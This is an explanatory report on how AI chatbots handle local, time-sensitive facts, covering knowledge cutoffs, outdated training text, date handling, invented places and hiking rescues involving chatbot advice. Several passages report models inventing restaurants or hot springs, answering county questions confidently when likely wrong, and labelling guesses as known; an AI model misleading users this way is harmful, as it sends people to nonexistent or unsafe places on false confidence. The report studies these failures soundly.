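# What AI systems do not know about local, current conditions, and how they can say so

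## Which facts a local answer depends on

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and use them to write replies. People now ask these chatbots questions they would once have asked a neighbour or a tourist office, such as whether a trail is open, when the tide turns, or whether a storm warning is still in force. The answers are correct only for one place and a limited time, but the models learn from text that comes from many places and stops at a certain date. How far a user can trust a reply therefore depends on which facts it relies on, where the system got each of them, and whether the user is told what is missing.

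### Basic terms

Training data is the text from which a model learns. Stored knowledge is what the model can answer from that training alone, without looking anything up. It is not a library of saved pages. Training adjusts a great many numbers inside the program, with the effect that a fact repeated on thousands of pages usually comes back intact, while a fact from a single page may come back garbled or not at all. The developer gives a date as the end of the training data, the knowledge cutoff, and nothing that happened later is in stored knowledge. (The effective cutoff, up to which the model in fact answers reliably on a subject, is often earlier.)

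Many chatbots can also do a live lookup, which means fetching information while answering, by web search or from a data feed such as a weather service's. A lookup gets past the cutoff, but a page fetched a second ago may describe last month's conditions. It helps to distinguish the observation time, when somebody measured or saw the condition, from the validity period, during which a statement about it holds. Most web pages do not state a validity period, but some do. For example, an avalanche advisory from the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center (2014), the office of the U.S. Forest Service's climbing rangers on that mountain in northern California, gives a publication time of 7:19 a.m. on 3 January 2014 and an expiry time 24 hours later.

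When a system does not have all the facts, it can add a caveat, abstain or defer. A caveat tells the user what the system does not know or could not check, for example that the latest snow report it found is nine days old. A disclaimer is a standard caveat attached to every reply whatever its content, such as a line saying that AI can make mistakes. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Deferral means directing the user to a named person or body with the authority or the current information to answer. One reply can state a mountain's height, add a caveat about the snow, abstain on the weather and defer to the rangers by giving their telephone number.

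### How fast a fact changes, and how small an area it covers

Local facts differ in how quickly they change and how wide an area they cover. The rule that a climber with worsening altitude sickness must go down changes slowly and applies on every high mountain. A campfire ban also covers a wide area, but it can end from one minute to the next. The BC Wildfire Service set the ban in British Columbia's coastal fire region to end at noon on 3 September 2026 (American Alpine Institute, *Climbing, Skiing, Mountain Rescue and Outdoor News from Here and Abroad*, 2026). A ranger station's telephone number concerns one building and may last for decades. The facts that are hardest to know change quickly and apply to a small area. For example, an avalanche warning on Weather Underground for the backcountry around Mount Shasta forecast heavy snow at about 10 p.m. that evening and danger until Friday.

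How fast a fact changes determines whether a model can rely on its stored knowledge at all. The size of the area the fact applies to has more to do with how much people have written about it, and so with how well the model is likely to have learned it.

### "Can we climb Mount Shasta this Saturday?"

A question that sounds like one request usually depends on several facts from different parts of this scheme. For a party asking about Mount Shasta in late August 2026, the answer depended on roughly these facts.

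| Fact | Late August 2026 | How long it stays true | Who knows it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 14,179 feet | Decades | Surveyors |
| Turnaround time | Noon | Years | The climbing rangers |
| Ranger station's telephone | 530-926-4511 | Years | The station |
| Snow and state of the routes | Clear Creek mostly free of snow; Avalanche Gulch not recommended | Days to weeks | Rangers and climbers just back from the route |
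| Forecast | Different every day | Hours to a few days | The weather service, then whoever is on the mountain |

An AI system's stored knowledge is good enough for Mount Shasta's height. Sources disagree slightly, and FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives both 14,179 and 14,163 feet, but a difference of 16 feet doesn't matter to a climber.

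The turnaround time is the hour at which a climbing party should head down, whether or not it has reached the summit. It leaves daylight for the descent and for a rescue if something goes wrong. It barely changes because it depends on daylight and on clouds, which tend to build in the afternoon. On a web page archived in January 2009, the avalanche specialist Eric White told climbers to plan on leaving the summit by noon. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center, in *08-24-26 General Conditions & Climbing Information* (2026), still recommended noon in one passage and "12 to 1 pm" in another.

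The telephone number has also stayed the same since at least January 2009, when the U.S. Forest Service listed it, but the opening hours have changed. The Forest Service page *Mount Shasta Ranger Station*, last updated in May 2025, gives Monday to Thursday, while the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's contact page gives Monday to Friday. Someone who calls on a Friday about a Saturday climb may therefore find the station closed.

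Snow reports can go out of date within weeks. The Mount Shasta Avalanche Center's *07-20-26 General Conditions & Climbing Information* (2026) described Avalanche Gulch, on the south side, as still climbable, with a serious risk of falling rock. Five weeks later the rangers advised against climbing it. Dates announced in advance can also change. In October 2025 the center said the upper part of the mountain road would close on 1 November, or sooner if heavy snow was coming. The gate was already shut by 27 October, when the rangers posted *10-27-25 General Conditions & Climbing Information* (2025). A system that had found only the first notice would have sent people up a closed road and cited an official source.

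The forecast goes out of date soonest, and even a fresh one has limits on this mountain, where cloud can cover the summit on a day that looks clear from below. The answer also depends on how fit and experienced the party is, which only the climbers know. The system can't find this on a web page and has to ask them.

### The Mount Shasta rescue, August 2026

On Saturday 29 August 2026, three novice climbers from Roseville, California, walked in from the Clear Creek trailhead and camped at about 8,400 feet. They left for the summit at 3 a.m. on Sunday with daypacks. According to the Forest Service timeline reported by FOX Weather, they were at 11,000 feet at about 1 p.m., debated turning back and went on. Two hours later, at a resting place called Mushroom Rock, one group of climbers advised them to go down and another encouraged them to continue. They reached the top at about 7 p.m., seven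 hours after the recommended turnaround time.

An hour into the descent, they called for directions because the phone they navigated by had died. In the dark they strayed off the route into Mud Creek Canyon, where one of them fell and hurt his knee. He had packed away his headlamp to save the battery. They spent the night at about 11,000 feet without enough food, water or warm clothing. Rangers reached them at 9:30 on Monday morning, and everyone walked out after several helicopter rescue attempts failed because of strong wind.

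The men told a deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and for what to pack, according to a Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office statement quoted in CBS News's *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta after ascent planned with incorrect AI*. The sheriff's office called this "a critical misstep", because on Gemini's advice they had taken far less food and water than they needed, and it urged climbers to call the ranger station before a trip. The Forest Service added that the party had also used YouTube and a smartphone app. "It wasn't terrible information," Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, told Jefferson Public Radio for *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). He said the men also had poor mountain sense and made bad decisions.

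None of these accounts reproduces what the men typed or what Gemini replied, so it is unknown whether Gemini ran a live lookup, mentioned the noon turnaround, attached any caveat or pointed to the rangers. The origin of the eight-hour plan is also uncertain. Engadget, in *PSA*, reported that Gemini supplied the figure, but the sheriff's statement mentions only the men's "planned 8 hour ascent". White's page gave a similar figure, seven to nine hours, as the usual time to the summit from Horse Camp, a starting point at 7,900 feet on another route. If the estimate came from Gemini, it may have been a fair average for climbers unlike these three, who needed sixteen hours.

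The choice of route was also sound. Five days before the men set out, the rangers had named Clear Creek the best late-season route for most people. The same advisory told climbers to turn round at noon, bring extra food and water, and carry light shelter and warm layers in case they had to spend the night out. All of this advice except the choice of route holds from year to year. The men therefore seem to have gone wrong on slow-changing facts, which a model could have had in stored knowledge, and in decisions they made above 11,000 feet. No one has reported that out-of-date information about the mountain played a part.

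### The Unnecessary Mountain rescue, April 2025

On 20 April 2025, two hikers in flat-soled sneakers became unsteady in snowy conditions on their way down Unnecessary Mountain, north of Vancouver, and volunteers from Lions Bay Search and Rescue helped them off. The team's leader, Brent Calkin, told the Vancouver Sun that the rescuers asked for the pair's boot sizes and carried boots and ski poles up to them, as Landymore repeats in *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger*. In a statement carried by The Squamish Reporter in *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025), the team warned that ChatGPT and Google Maps can be a poor choice for finding a way through the mountains, where conditions may change quickly as a hiker gains height.

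Here too the press accounts contain no transcript, and they don't make clear what each of the two tools contributed. *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, attributes the harm to output that was inaccurate or lacking in detail. But that text is AI-generated, and the rescuers' published remarks don't establish what ChatGPT's output was. Maria Masiar, a search manager with the same team, told The Narwhal about a group who wanted to write a song about climbing a mountain, asked an AI for suggestions and got Unnecessary Mountain. It is unclear whether that was the same rescue.

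A current snow report would have helped the two hikers, but an AI system could have warned them without one. Stephen Hui, who wrote the guidebook *105 Hikes*, told the Vancouver Sun that hikers can reach the region's summits only from July to October. A system with that rule in its stored knowledge and access to the current date could have told them that April was too early. Calkin tried ChatGPT himself and found that the quality of its answers depended a good deal on asking a good question, which is difficult for a beginner who does not know to ask about snow.

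The Google Maps part of the story doesn't involve a language model. The Narwhal describes a later party on a nearby ridge. Google Maps had shown them a time of 5 hours and 13 minutes for a hike that can take 8 to 14 hours. Google explained that it designs walking directions for streets and calculates times from standard walking speeds.

### What the rescue figures show

No rescue service in these accounts publishes a regular count of AI-planned trips. The closest figure is Meyers's own count of three incidents involving AI on Mount Shasta in 2026, the first he had seen. One required a rescue. The other two involved a visitor with a very bad AI-made map and a woman camping in a prohibited area because, she said, ChatGPT had told her she could.

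The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming said the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26 percent in a year, according to *Using AI to plan backcountry trips Is getting people into big trouble* (2026), a story republished by Mother Jones. Rescues have not increased so far. Meyers's office averages a dozen a year, and 2026 was on track for an ordinary year. Wyoming had 312 search-and-rescue calls in 2026 at the time of writing, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024.

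News outlets keep reporting individual cases. Digital Trends, in *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland*, described two hikers who followed a shortcut from ChatGPT in July 2026 and had to be lifted out of the Tatra Mountains by helicopter. *A teen used AI to plan a hiking route*, in Popular Science, described a 16-year-old who got stuck on a cliff in British Columbia. Mother Jones reported that he later said he had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. Such cases reach the news partly because a chatbot was involved, but people also got lost using their phones before chatbots. The television station KOBI reported on an earlier Shasta party who had "Googled a faster route down". These cases are good evidence of how a local answer can fail, but not of how often it does or whether the same people would have fared better with another source.

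### The stages of an answer

To answer a local question, an AI system first has to establish which place the user means and what today's date is, since it otherwise can't tell which day "this Saturday" refers to. It then either answers from stored knowledge or does a live lookup. If it looks something up, it has to judge whether the result concerns the right place, how old the observation is and whether the source could have known. Finally, it words the reply, using caveats, dated citations or deferral to address any remaining gaps.

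## How stored knowledge goes out of date

An answer from stored knowledge can be wrong because the model never learned the fact properly, or because the fact has changed since somebody wrote it down. Both problems begin before the knowledge cutoff. A model's knowledge becomes sparse well before that date, and much of what it learned was already old.

### Why a cutoff is not a clean line

People keep writing about the events of any given month for years. If an avalanche closes a road in March, the first notice appears the same day, an accident report may follow in the summer, and a guidebook may describe the detour two years later. A model whose training data ends in April can learn about the closure only from the first notice. The training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, runs to 2023. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van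 Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found that the most common year in phrases of the form "In 2015" was 2008 in the first stage of training and 2010 in the second. The delay in writing about events can't be the only reason the peak is so early, but the finding shows how much of the text refers to earlier years.

Training data also contains old and new versions of the same fact. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit collects in batches. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a batch from 2023 contains many Wikipedia articles in versions from earlier years, as far back as 2016. Other websites copy articles and may never update them. Developers run programs that delete duplicates, but these programs miss copies that differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. The developer of RedPajama, an open model, added a copy of Wikipedia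 from March 2023, but more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles in the training data were still versions from before 2023.

A model can therefore have learned about a change and still give the old answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested this with Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old unit in 89 to 100 percent of their answers about places absorbed in the reform. Many models had learned about the reform and gave the new units when a question named it. But someone who types an old address doesn't name the reform, so they get the old unit. The study did not examine training data, so the abundance of older text is a likely but unproven explanation.

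### How researchers estimate an effective cutoff

Cheng and colleagues introduced the distinction between stated and effective cutoffs. They defined the effective cutoff separately for each source, as the date of the version of that source that the model matches most closely.

For Wikipedia, they downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated the model's perplexity on the opening of each version, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to each next word. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the scores and averaged the rest. They then rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1. The month with the lowest value is the effective cutoff.

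The method gave the right date where the researchers could check it. The Pile, a public training collection, gives triple weight to a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on the Pile had their lowest perplexity for that month. Models trained on RedPajama had their lowest perplexity for mid-2019, nearly four years before the date of RedPajama's Wikipedia copy.

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues point out in *LLMLagBench* (2025) that perplexity tests need access to a model's probabilities, which restricts them to open models. They instead asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Each question asked for a detail that was hard to predict, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure identified the dates at which the average score dropped abruptly.

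Many models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Refusals rose from 29 to 47 percent at the first drop, so part of that drop may reflect training to refuse rather than missing knowledge. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that nine older models' accuracy on notable events was fairly steady for 2015 to 2022 and fell for 2023 to 2025, while most of the models refused more often.

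### Stated cutoffs of current models

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison in *FinCutBench*. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public that month, such as an interest-rate decision. They asked a model each question three times without web access and plotted its accuracy by month. They then fitted a line that starts flat at a high level, falls steadily, and stays flat at a low level. Their measured date is the first month at the low level. The table compares this date with the cutoffs they found in the developers' documentation.

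| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of decline | From stated cutoff to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | 8½ months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 for some subjects | March 2026 | 7 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 20 months |

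Developers don't all mean the same thing by a cutoff. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data, which implies that the model learned little from the last five months of text. Li and colleagues found no overall cutoff for the Qwen models or for the version of DeepSeek they tested.

The stated dates in the table look accurate, or even cautious, but each measured date marks the end of a decline in accuracy that began earlier. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall after October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37.0 percent of the questions for January 2025 and 27.2 percent of those for February. Guessing alone would give 25 percent, so it had learned few of these facts, even those from before its cutoff.

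Other tests place the effective cutoff earlier than the stated one. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave 15 models from seven developers a date and asked each model 20 times for the economic outcome that followed. Jia defined the effective cutoff as the last month in which the recall rate exceeded one in ten. Some effective cutoffs were up to eight months earlier than the stated ones. The two studies used different models, questions and thresholds, so their results don't contradict each other.

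How recent a model's knowledge is also depends on the subject. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B. Pęzik and colleagues found the model's last sharp drop in performance on questions about news from September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy on U.S. economic figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions fell to the level of guessing for dates after mid-2021. Neither study covers trails, tides or clinic hours. A stated cutoff is therefore weak evidence of how recent a model's knowledge of a particular trail is.

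Asking a model for its cutoff date is not much use either. Grok 4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, a year earlier than the date its developer states, and Pęzik and colleagues' measurements support the developer's date. Qian and colleagues offered models every possible answer in two versions, one labelled as known and one as a guess. GPT-5 could answer 76 percent of the main set of questions correctly but chose answers labelled as known for only 38 percent. Llama 3.3 70B made the more dangerous error of choosing answers labelled as known up to early 2023, well over a year past the point where its accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

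A model may also give an outdated answer without warning the user. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model applied older, laxer U.S. standards and did not mention that the European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's measured cutoff.

### What a model assumes about today's date

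A language model has no clock. Its reply depends on what it learned in training and on the text it receives, so it can use the current date only if that text includes it.

Many AI systems give the model the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes how this works in open models from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI. The chat template, the code that formats each request before the model processes it, usually reads the computer's clock and writes the date into the system prompt, a block of instructions that the user doesn't see. The Mistral and IBM templates do this only if the developer has not supplied a system prompt. A tourist office that writes its own instructions for a chatbot built on a Mistral or IBM model could therefore remove the date without noticing.

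A model that isn't given the date estimates it from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the current year in ten different ways. They also inferred the year from grammar, by checking whether models continued the words "In 2025 there" with a past-tense verb or with one such as "is" or "will". In models trained to follow instructions, both estimates fell within a year of the end of the data used in the final phase of training. A model whose data ended in early 2025 would tend to answer in late 2026 as if 2025 had barely ended. It could put "this Saturday" on the wrong date and treat a trail report from the previous season as current.

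Supplying the date solves only part of the problem. In the same experiments, a date in the system prompt changed the year that the models stated in 94.6 percent of cases, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7 percent. The Vietnamese place names are a more practical example. Four models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, and Meta's Muse Glimmer) did respond to a date after the reform. The share of their answers that gave only the old unit fell from 6–70 percent to 0–38 percent, depending on the model.

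The date can also change answers that have nothing to do with it. Zahran and colleagues tested six fairly small models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. In the typical test, switching between two plausible dates changed 6.6 percent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Overall scores moved by only about two percentage points, so the changes look more like noise than harm.

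A developer can avoid some of these errors by giving the model the weekday, date and local time at the place in question, and by having ordinary software rather than the model calculate how old a report is.

### How likely a stored fact is to still hold

Once the system knows today's date, it can estimate whether a fact of a given age still holds. The simplest model assumes that a certain kind of fact lasts D days on average, and that it is equally likely to change on any day, however long it has already lasted. The chance of a change on one day is then 1/D. The fact survives one day with probability 1 − 1/D and t days with probability (1 − 1/D) multiplied by itself t times. Unless D is very small, this is close to

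P(t) = exp(−t/D)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

If a model learned 300 days ago that a trail was closed, and trail closures last 60 days on average, the chance that the closure is still in force is exp(−5), or about 0.7 percent. If the model learned a clinic's opening hours on the same day, and a clinic keeps the same hours for three years (1,095 days) on average, the chance that those hours still hold is exp(−0.27), or about 76 percent. Both averages are assumed for illustration. Even for the clinic, about one user in four would get outdated hours.

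The formula also gives the age at which a fact needs checking. If a developer wants at least a 90 percent chance that a stored fact still holds, the closure meets that standard for 6 days and the clinic hours for 115. On 1 November 2026, every stated cutoff in the table above was at least 124 days old, so by this standard none of those models should have given the clinic's hours from stored knowledge alone. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cutoff was 611 days old, the chance that the hours still held was at most 57 percent, because a fact's age counts from when it was observed, and the page from which the model learned the hours may have been years old at the cutoff.

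To estimate D, a developer needs a record of past changes, such as dated copies of a clinic's website. For example, in Qian and colleagues' data, which begin in 1999, the Federal Reserve's interest-rate target stayed unchanged in 78 percent of months, so it changed about once every 4.5 months. Under the model, the chance of ten months without a change is then 8 percent. But real changes come in clusters, with long quiet stretches between them. The Federal Reserve kept its target near zero for seven years from December 2008, which would be practically impossible under the model.

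An average can also be misleading when it combines closures with different causes. Suppose that half of all trail closures are due to fallen trees and last about 10 days on average, while the other half are due to washed-out bridges and last about 110 days. The overall average is still 60 days, but the chance that a closure remains in force after 300 days is now about 3 percent, about five times the earlier figure. If the system knows the reason for a closure, it should use the average for that reason.

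More seriously for safety, a low P(t) doesn't mean that the trail is open, because P(t) is only the chance that nothing has changed. The old closure has probably ended, but another may have begun. If closures last 60 days on average and the trail then stays open for 600, it is closed about 9 percent of the time (60 days out of every 660). A system that concludes from an expired closure that the trail must be open risks giving a false all-clear, saying that a danger is absent or over when it is not.

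The model also fails for seasonal facts, because they recur. Clear Creek on Mount Shasta was mostly free of snow in late August 2026. Under the formula, that report would be nearly worthless a year later, yet it may be a better guide to conditions in late August 2027 than a report from May 2027. For snow, river levels or the opening of mountain roads, the time of year of an observation can matter more than its age.

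Some changes are also scheduled. The campfire ban on the British Columbia coast had an announced end date, so a system that knew the date did not need to estimate how long bans usually last. It still had to allow for a change of plan, such as the early closure of the road on Mount Shasta. When a source states how long its information is valid, the system should treat the information as expired at the end of that period and use the formula only to estimate the risk of an earlier change.

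## Why small places are known worse than large ones

Estimating how long a fact stays true helps only if the model learned the fact. A model has few pages to learn from about a rural county or an out-of-the-way suburb, and the wording of its reply doesn't show how little it learned.

### How a model fills a gap

A language model writes a reply one short piece of text at a time, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. If someone asks for the most famous museum in Paris, nearly all the probability falls on one name, because a vast number of pages repeat it. If someone asks for a clinic in a town of 900 people, the probability spreads over many names, none of them likely. The model still gives one of these names unless it has been trained to decline in such cases.

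The result usually looks right because the model has read about thousands of clinics elsewhere. It can follow their pattern and combine the town's name with "Family Health Center", an address on Main Street and a telephone number with the correct area code. It can learn this clinic's actual details only from the few pages that mention it, but it writes just as fluently when it doesn't know them.

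Local questions also often require a list, such as all the pharmacies in a town, and recalling a complete list is hard even for famous subjects. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions, each requiring a list of 3 to 10 items from a Wikipedia table on a popular subject such as sport or film. Without extended reasoning, no model reached 37 percent on a score that accounted for both missing and wrong items.

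Some invented places have drawn visitors. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, January 2026) describes an AI-generated blog post that recommended the "Weldborough Hot Springs" in Tasmania. Weldborough is a real rural town about 110 kilometres from Launceston, but it has no hot springs. According to Ynetnews' *Tourists traveled to paradise hot springs in Tasmania*, in late 2025 two tourists in Peru climbed to 4,000 metres without phone reception, looking for a canyon that a chatbot had made up.

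Ynetnews also quotes the tourism researcher Anne Hardy, who said that about 90 percent of AI-generated itineraries contain at least one error. Most of the entries in them could still be right. If an itinerary has 20 entries and each has an independent 11 percent chance of being wrong, about 90 percent of such itineraries will contain an error.

A case from Romania looks similar but may have a different cause. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, thousands of people travelled to the village of Jurilovca after ChatGPT and other systems wrongly confirmed a festival there. The summary adds that nobody organised the festival "this year", which suggests it had taken place before. If so, the systems extrapolated from earlier years rather than inventing the event, and checking that the festival existed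 would not have caught the mistake.

### Restaurants in 304 city neighbourhoods

In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) measured how often models invent restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each request gave a neighbourhood's name and coordinates, described the user by age, sex, income and whether they lived nearby or were visiting, and asked for exactly ten restaurants within 5 kilometres. With 320 user profiles per neighbourhood, five models and two versions of the experiment, they made nearly a million requests. They then looked for each restaurant name in a database of real food businesses from 2024.

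On average, 31.1 percent of the names matched no real restaurant in the area. Chen and colleagues count all of these as hallucinations, but some may be real restaurants that lie just outside the radius, closed before 2024, or opened later. To check for new openings, the researchers repeated the comparison with listings from 2026. The neighbourhood rates correlated almost perfectly with the first set (0.986), which supports the geographic pattern but doesn't settle the overall hallucination rate.

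The rate also counts each different name once per neighbourhood, however many times the model gave it. If models repeat real names more often than invented ones, a user would see fewer than 31 unmatched names in 100. The prompt also required ten names and no other text, so the models could not add a caveat or give a shorter list. A chatbot that is free to express doubt might do better.

In New York, the share of unmatched names was lowest in Manhattan and rose towards several outer neighbourhoods. In Houston it rose from the centre outwards. When Chen and colleagues held the other characteristics they had measured constant, unmatched names were more common in neighbourhoods where restaurants had fewer visits and fewer Yelp reviews, fewer residents had a university degree, and population density was lower. The association with visits was the strongest, more than three times as strong as the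 association with reviews.

Income worked in the opposite direction, since richer neighbourhoods had more unmatched names, other things equal. Chen and colleagues suggest that these areas may have more small restaurants that locals know well but few people write about. The amount of public attention a place receives therefore fits the pattern better than poverty, which doesn't explain it alone. However, the study did not examine training data, so its evidence that scarce text leads to invention is indirect.

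Newer models did better. The share of unmatched names fell from 35.2 percent for GPT-4o mini to 24.3 percent for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But about a quarter of the names from the two 2026 models still matched nothing, even though people write about these cities far more than most. The study did not include OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

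### Questions about American counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) went beyond the large cities, testing 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 14,782 questions about 526 U.S. counties. Of the questions, 6,120 came from the census and other official records, 4,662 from local news of 2020 and 2021, and 4,000 from local discussion groups on Reddit between January 2024 and March 2025.

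Half of the questions from official records asked for a number, such as how many public libraries a county had in 2022. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2 percent of the true figure. A second model graded the answers in words, and it agreed with human judges in 96 percent of 200 cases. The table gives the results for the main commercial models, in percent.

| Model | Answers in words: correct | Answers in words: attempted | Numbers: correct | Numbers: attempted |
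|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 99.6 | 6.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 with web search | 35.6 | 92.9 | 15.5 | 92.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 100.0 | 7.1 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 100.0 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 56.8 | 91.7 | 12.8 | 100.0 |

The low scores for numbers are less alarming than they look, since few residents could state their county's average commuting time to within 2 percent. It is more worrying that models answer when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-4o declined about 60 percent of these questions, while GPT-4.1 declined none and scored the same 6.2 percent. If the score counts a refusal as a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 answered more questions but got no more of them right, and users got wrong figures where GPT-4o would have declined to answer.

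The models' stated confidence also did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Gao and colleagues asked the models to state in words how confident they were, then correlated this with whether their answers were correct. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.29 for GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model without web search, it was −0.09, so its stated confidence gave no useful warning of errors.

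Larger models didn't necessarily know more. Among the Qwen models, the smallest got 22.9 percent of the answers in words right, while the other four, with 14 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored between 27 and 28 percent. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how the models work internally. Scarce text could explain the result just as well, because extra capacity doesn't help a model store information that wasn't in its training text.

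Some of the errors have to do with time as well as place, because GPT-4o's stated cutoff is October 2023, before any of the Reddit discussions began. The scores show that models know little at county level, but they combine urban, suburban and rural counties, so they don't show how much less the models know about a rural county than about Chicago's.

### Other countries and languages

Almeida and colleagues provide clearer evidence by comparing countries. They tested nine models on questions drawn from news sources cited on Wikipedia's yearly pages about 22 countries, and all nine did worse on some countries than on others. For 12 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, in places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

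When the researchers used only events before 2023, which every model's training data should have covered, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, so training cutoffs don't explain the gap. Some of these figures rest on few questions, though. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 31 English questions about events before 2023.

For these earlier events, the researchers ranked the countries by the models' average accuracy and by the size of their economies. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, against only 0.15 for accuracy and population. The models therefore tend to do badly on countries with many people but small economies. The abstract also gives a correlation of more than 0.7, but that figure compares values instead of ranks and covers only questions in each country's own language. For questions in English, the equivalent figure is 0.56. Twenty-two countries are too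 few to separate the effects of wealth, schooling and the amount of news in English, but all three affect how much text a country produces.

In 10 of the 16 countries where English isn't the main language, asking in the local language changed accuracy by less than 3 percent on average. But accuracy dropped sharply in Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea, and in Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia. When someone asks in one of these languages about a nearby village, the model may have been trained on little text about the village and little text in the language.

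Even a very large city can be poorly covered. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about Beijing, London and New York. One question offered a real library in Beijing, an invented café and "none of the other options". All seven models in the comparison identified real places better in New York than in the other two cities. Qwen2.5 72B, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 51 percent for New York and 40 percent for Beijing, where guessing would have given 41 percent.

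These models are now old, but their errors are instructive. Models overlooked real places more often, relative to choosing invented ones, than Wang and colleagues had expected. In the restaurant study, the models had to supply ten names, so they could not leave places out. How often a model invents a place therefore depends partly on whether it has another option.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates questions whose answer depends on the region or jurisdiction from those that usually require local-language sources or familiarity with the area. More text about a region's cooking or customs would help a model with the second kind, but with the first kind it may know every possible answer and still not know which one applies.

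*Location Not Found* (2026) focuses on questions whose answers depend on location. The legal drinking age, for example, has at least three correct answers in English-speaking countries: 18, 19 and 21. For Spanish, the benchmark covers 20 countries. If a user asks in Spanish which number to call in an emergency, the language alone doesn't identify their country, and a system that assumes Spain or Mexico could give the wrong number. If the device doesn't share its location, the system has to ask where the user is.

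### Web search and verified lists

Web search helped less in the restaurant study than one might expect, given that looking things up should help most where stored knowledge is weakest. With search, GPT-6 Luna gave significantly fewer unmatched names in only two of the five cities. The neighbourhoods with the most unmatched names stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.88 between the results with and without search. In three cities, the model mentioned a significantly smaller share of the real restaurants when it searched.

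Search also had mixed effects on the county questions. It raised GPT-4.1's score on numbers from 6.2 to 15.5 percent but lowered its score on answers in words from 47.0 to 35.6 percent. Part of that drop came from questions the model now declined, but these made up only 7.1 percent of the total, and accuracy fell by 11.4 points. Assuming again that a refusal counts as incorrect, the model must also have given more wrong answers.

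With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 52.5 to 56.8 percent on answers in words, a gain of 4.3 points. Gao and colleagues report a gain of 13.6 points for Gemini, but that is the difference between Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search helped users more than the 4.3 points suggest, because Pro with search also declined 8.3 percent of the questions. On the same assumption, its wrong answers fell from 47.5 to 34.9 percent of the total. Both models in this comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may search better. But the restaurant study suggests that the problem remains, and the reasons have much to do with which pages a search finds.

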